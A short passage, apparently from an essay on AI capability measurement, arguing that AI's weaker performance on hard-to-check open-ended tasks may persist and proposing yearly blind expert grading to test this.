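The gap will probably narrow on any fixed set of tasks, as it did when Epoch's staff began to automate basic charts. It may persist in the work people want to delegate next, because they tend to hand over the easily checked parts first. Researchers could test this by having experts grade the same open-ended tasks every year, without knowing which drafts people wrote. They could then compare the trend with progress on checkable tasks of similar length.
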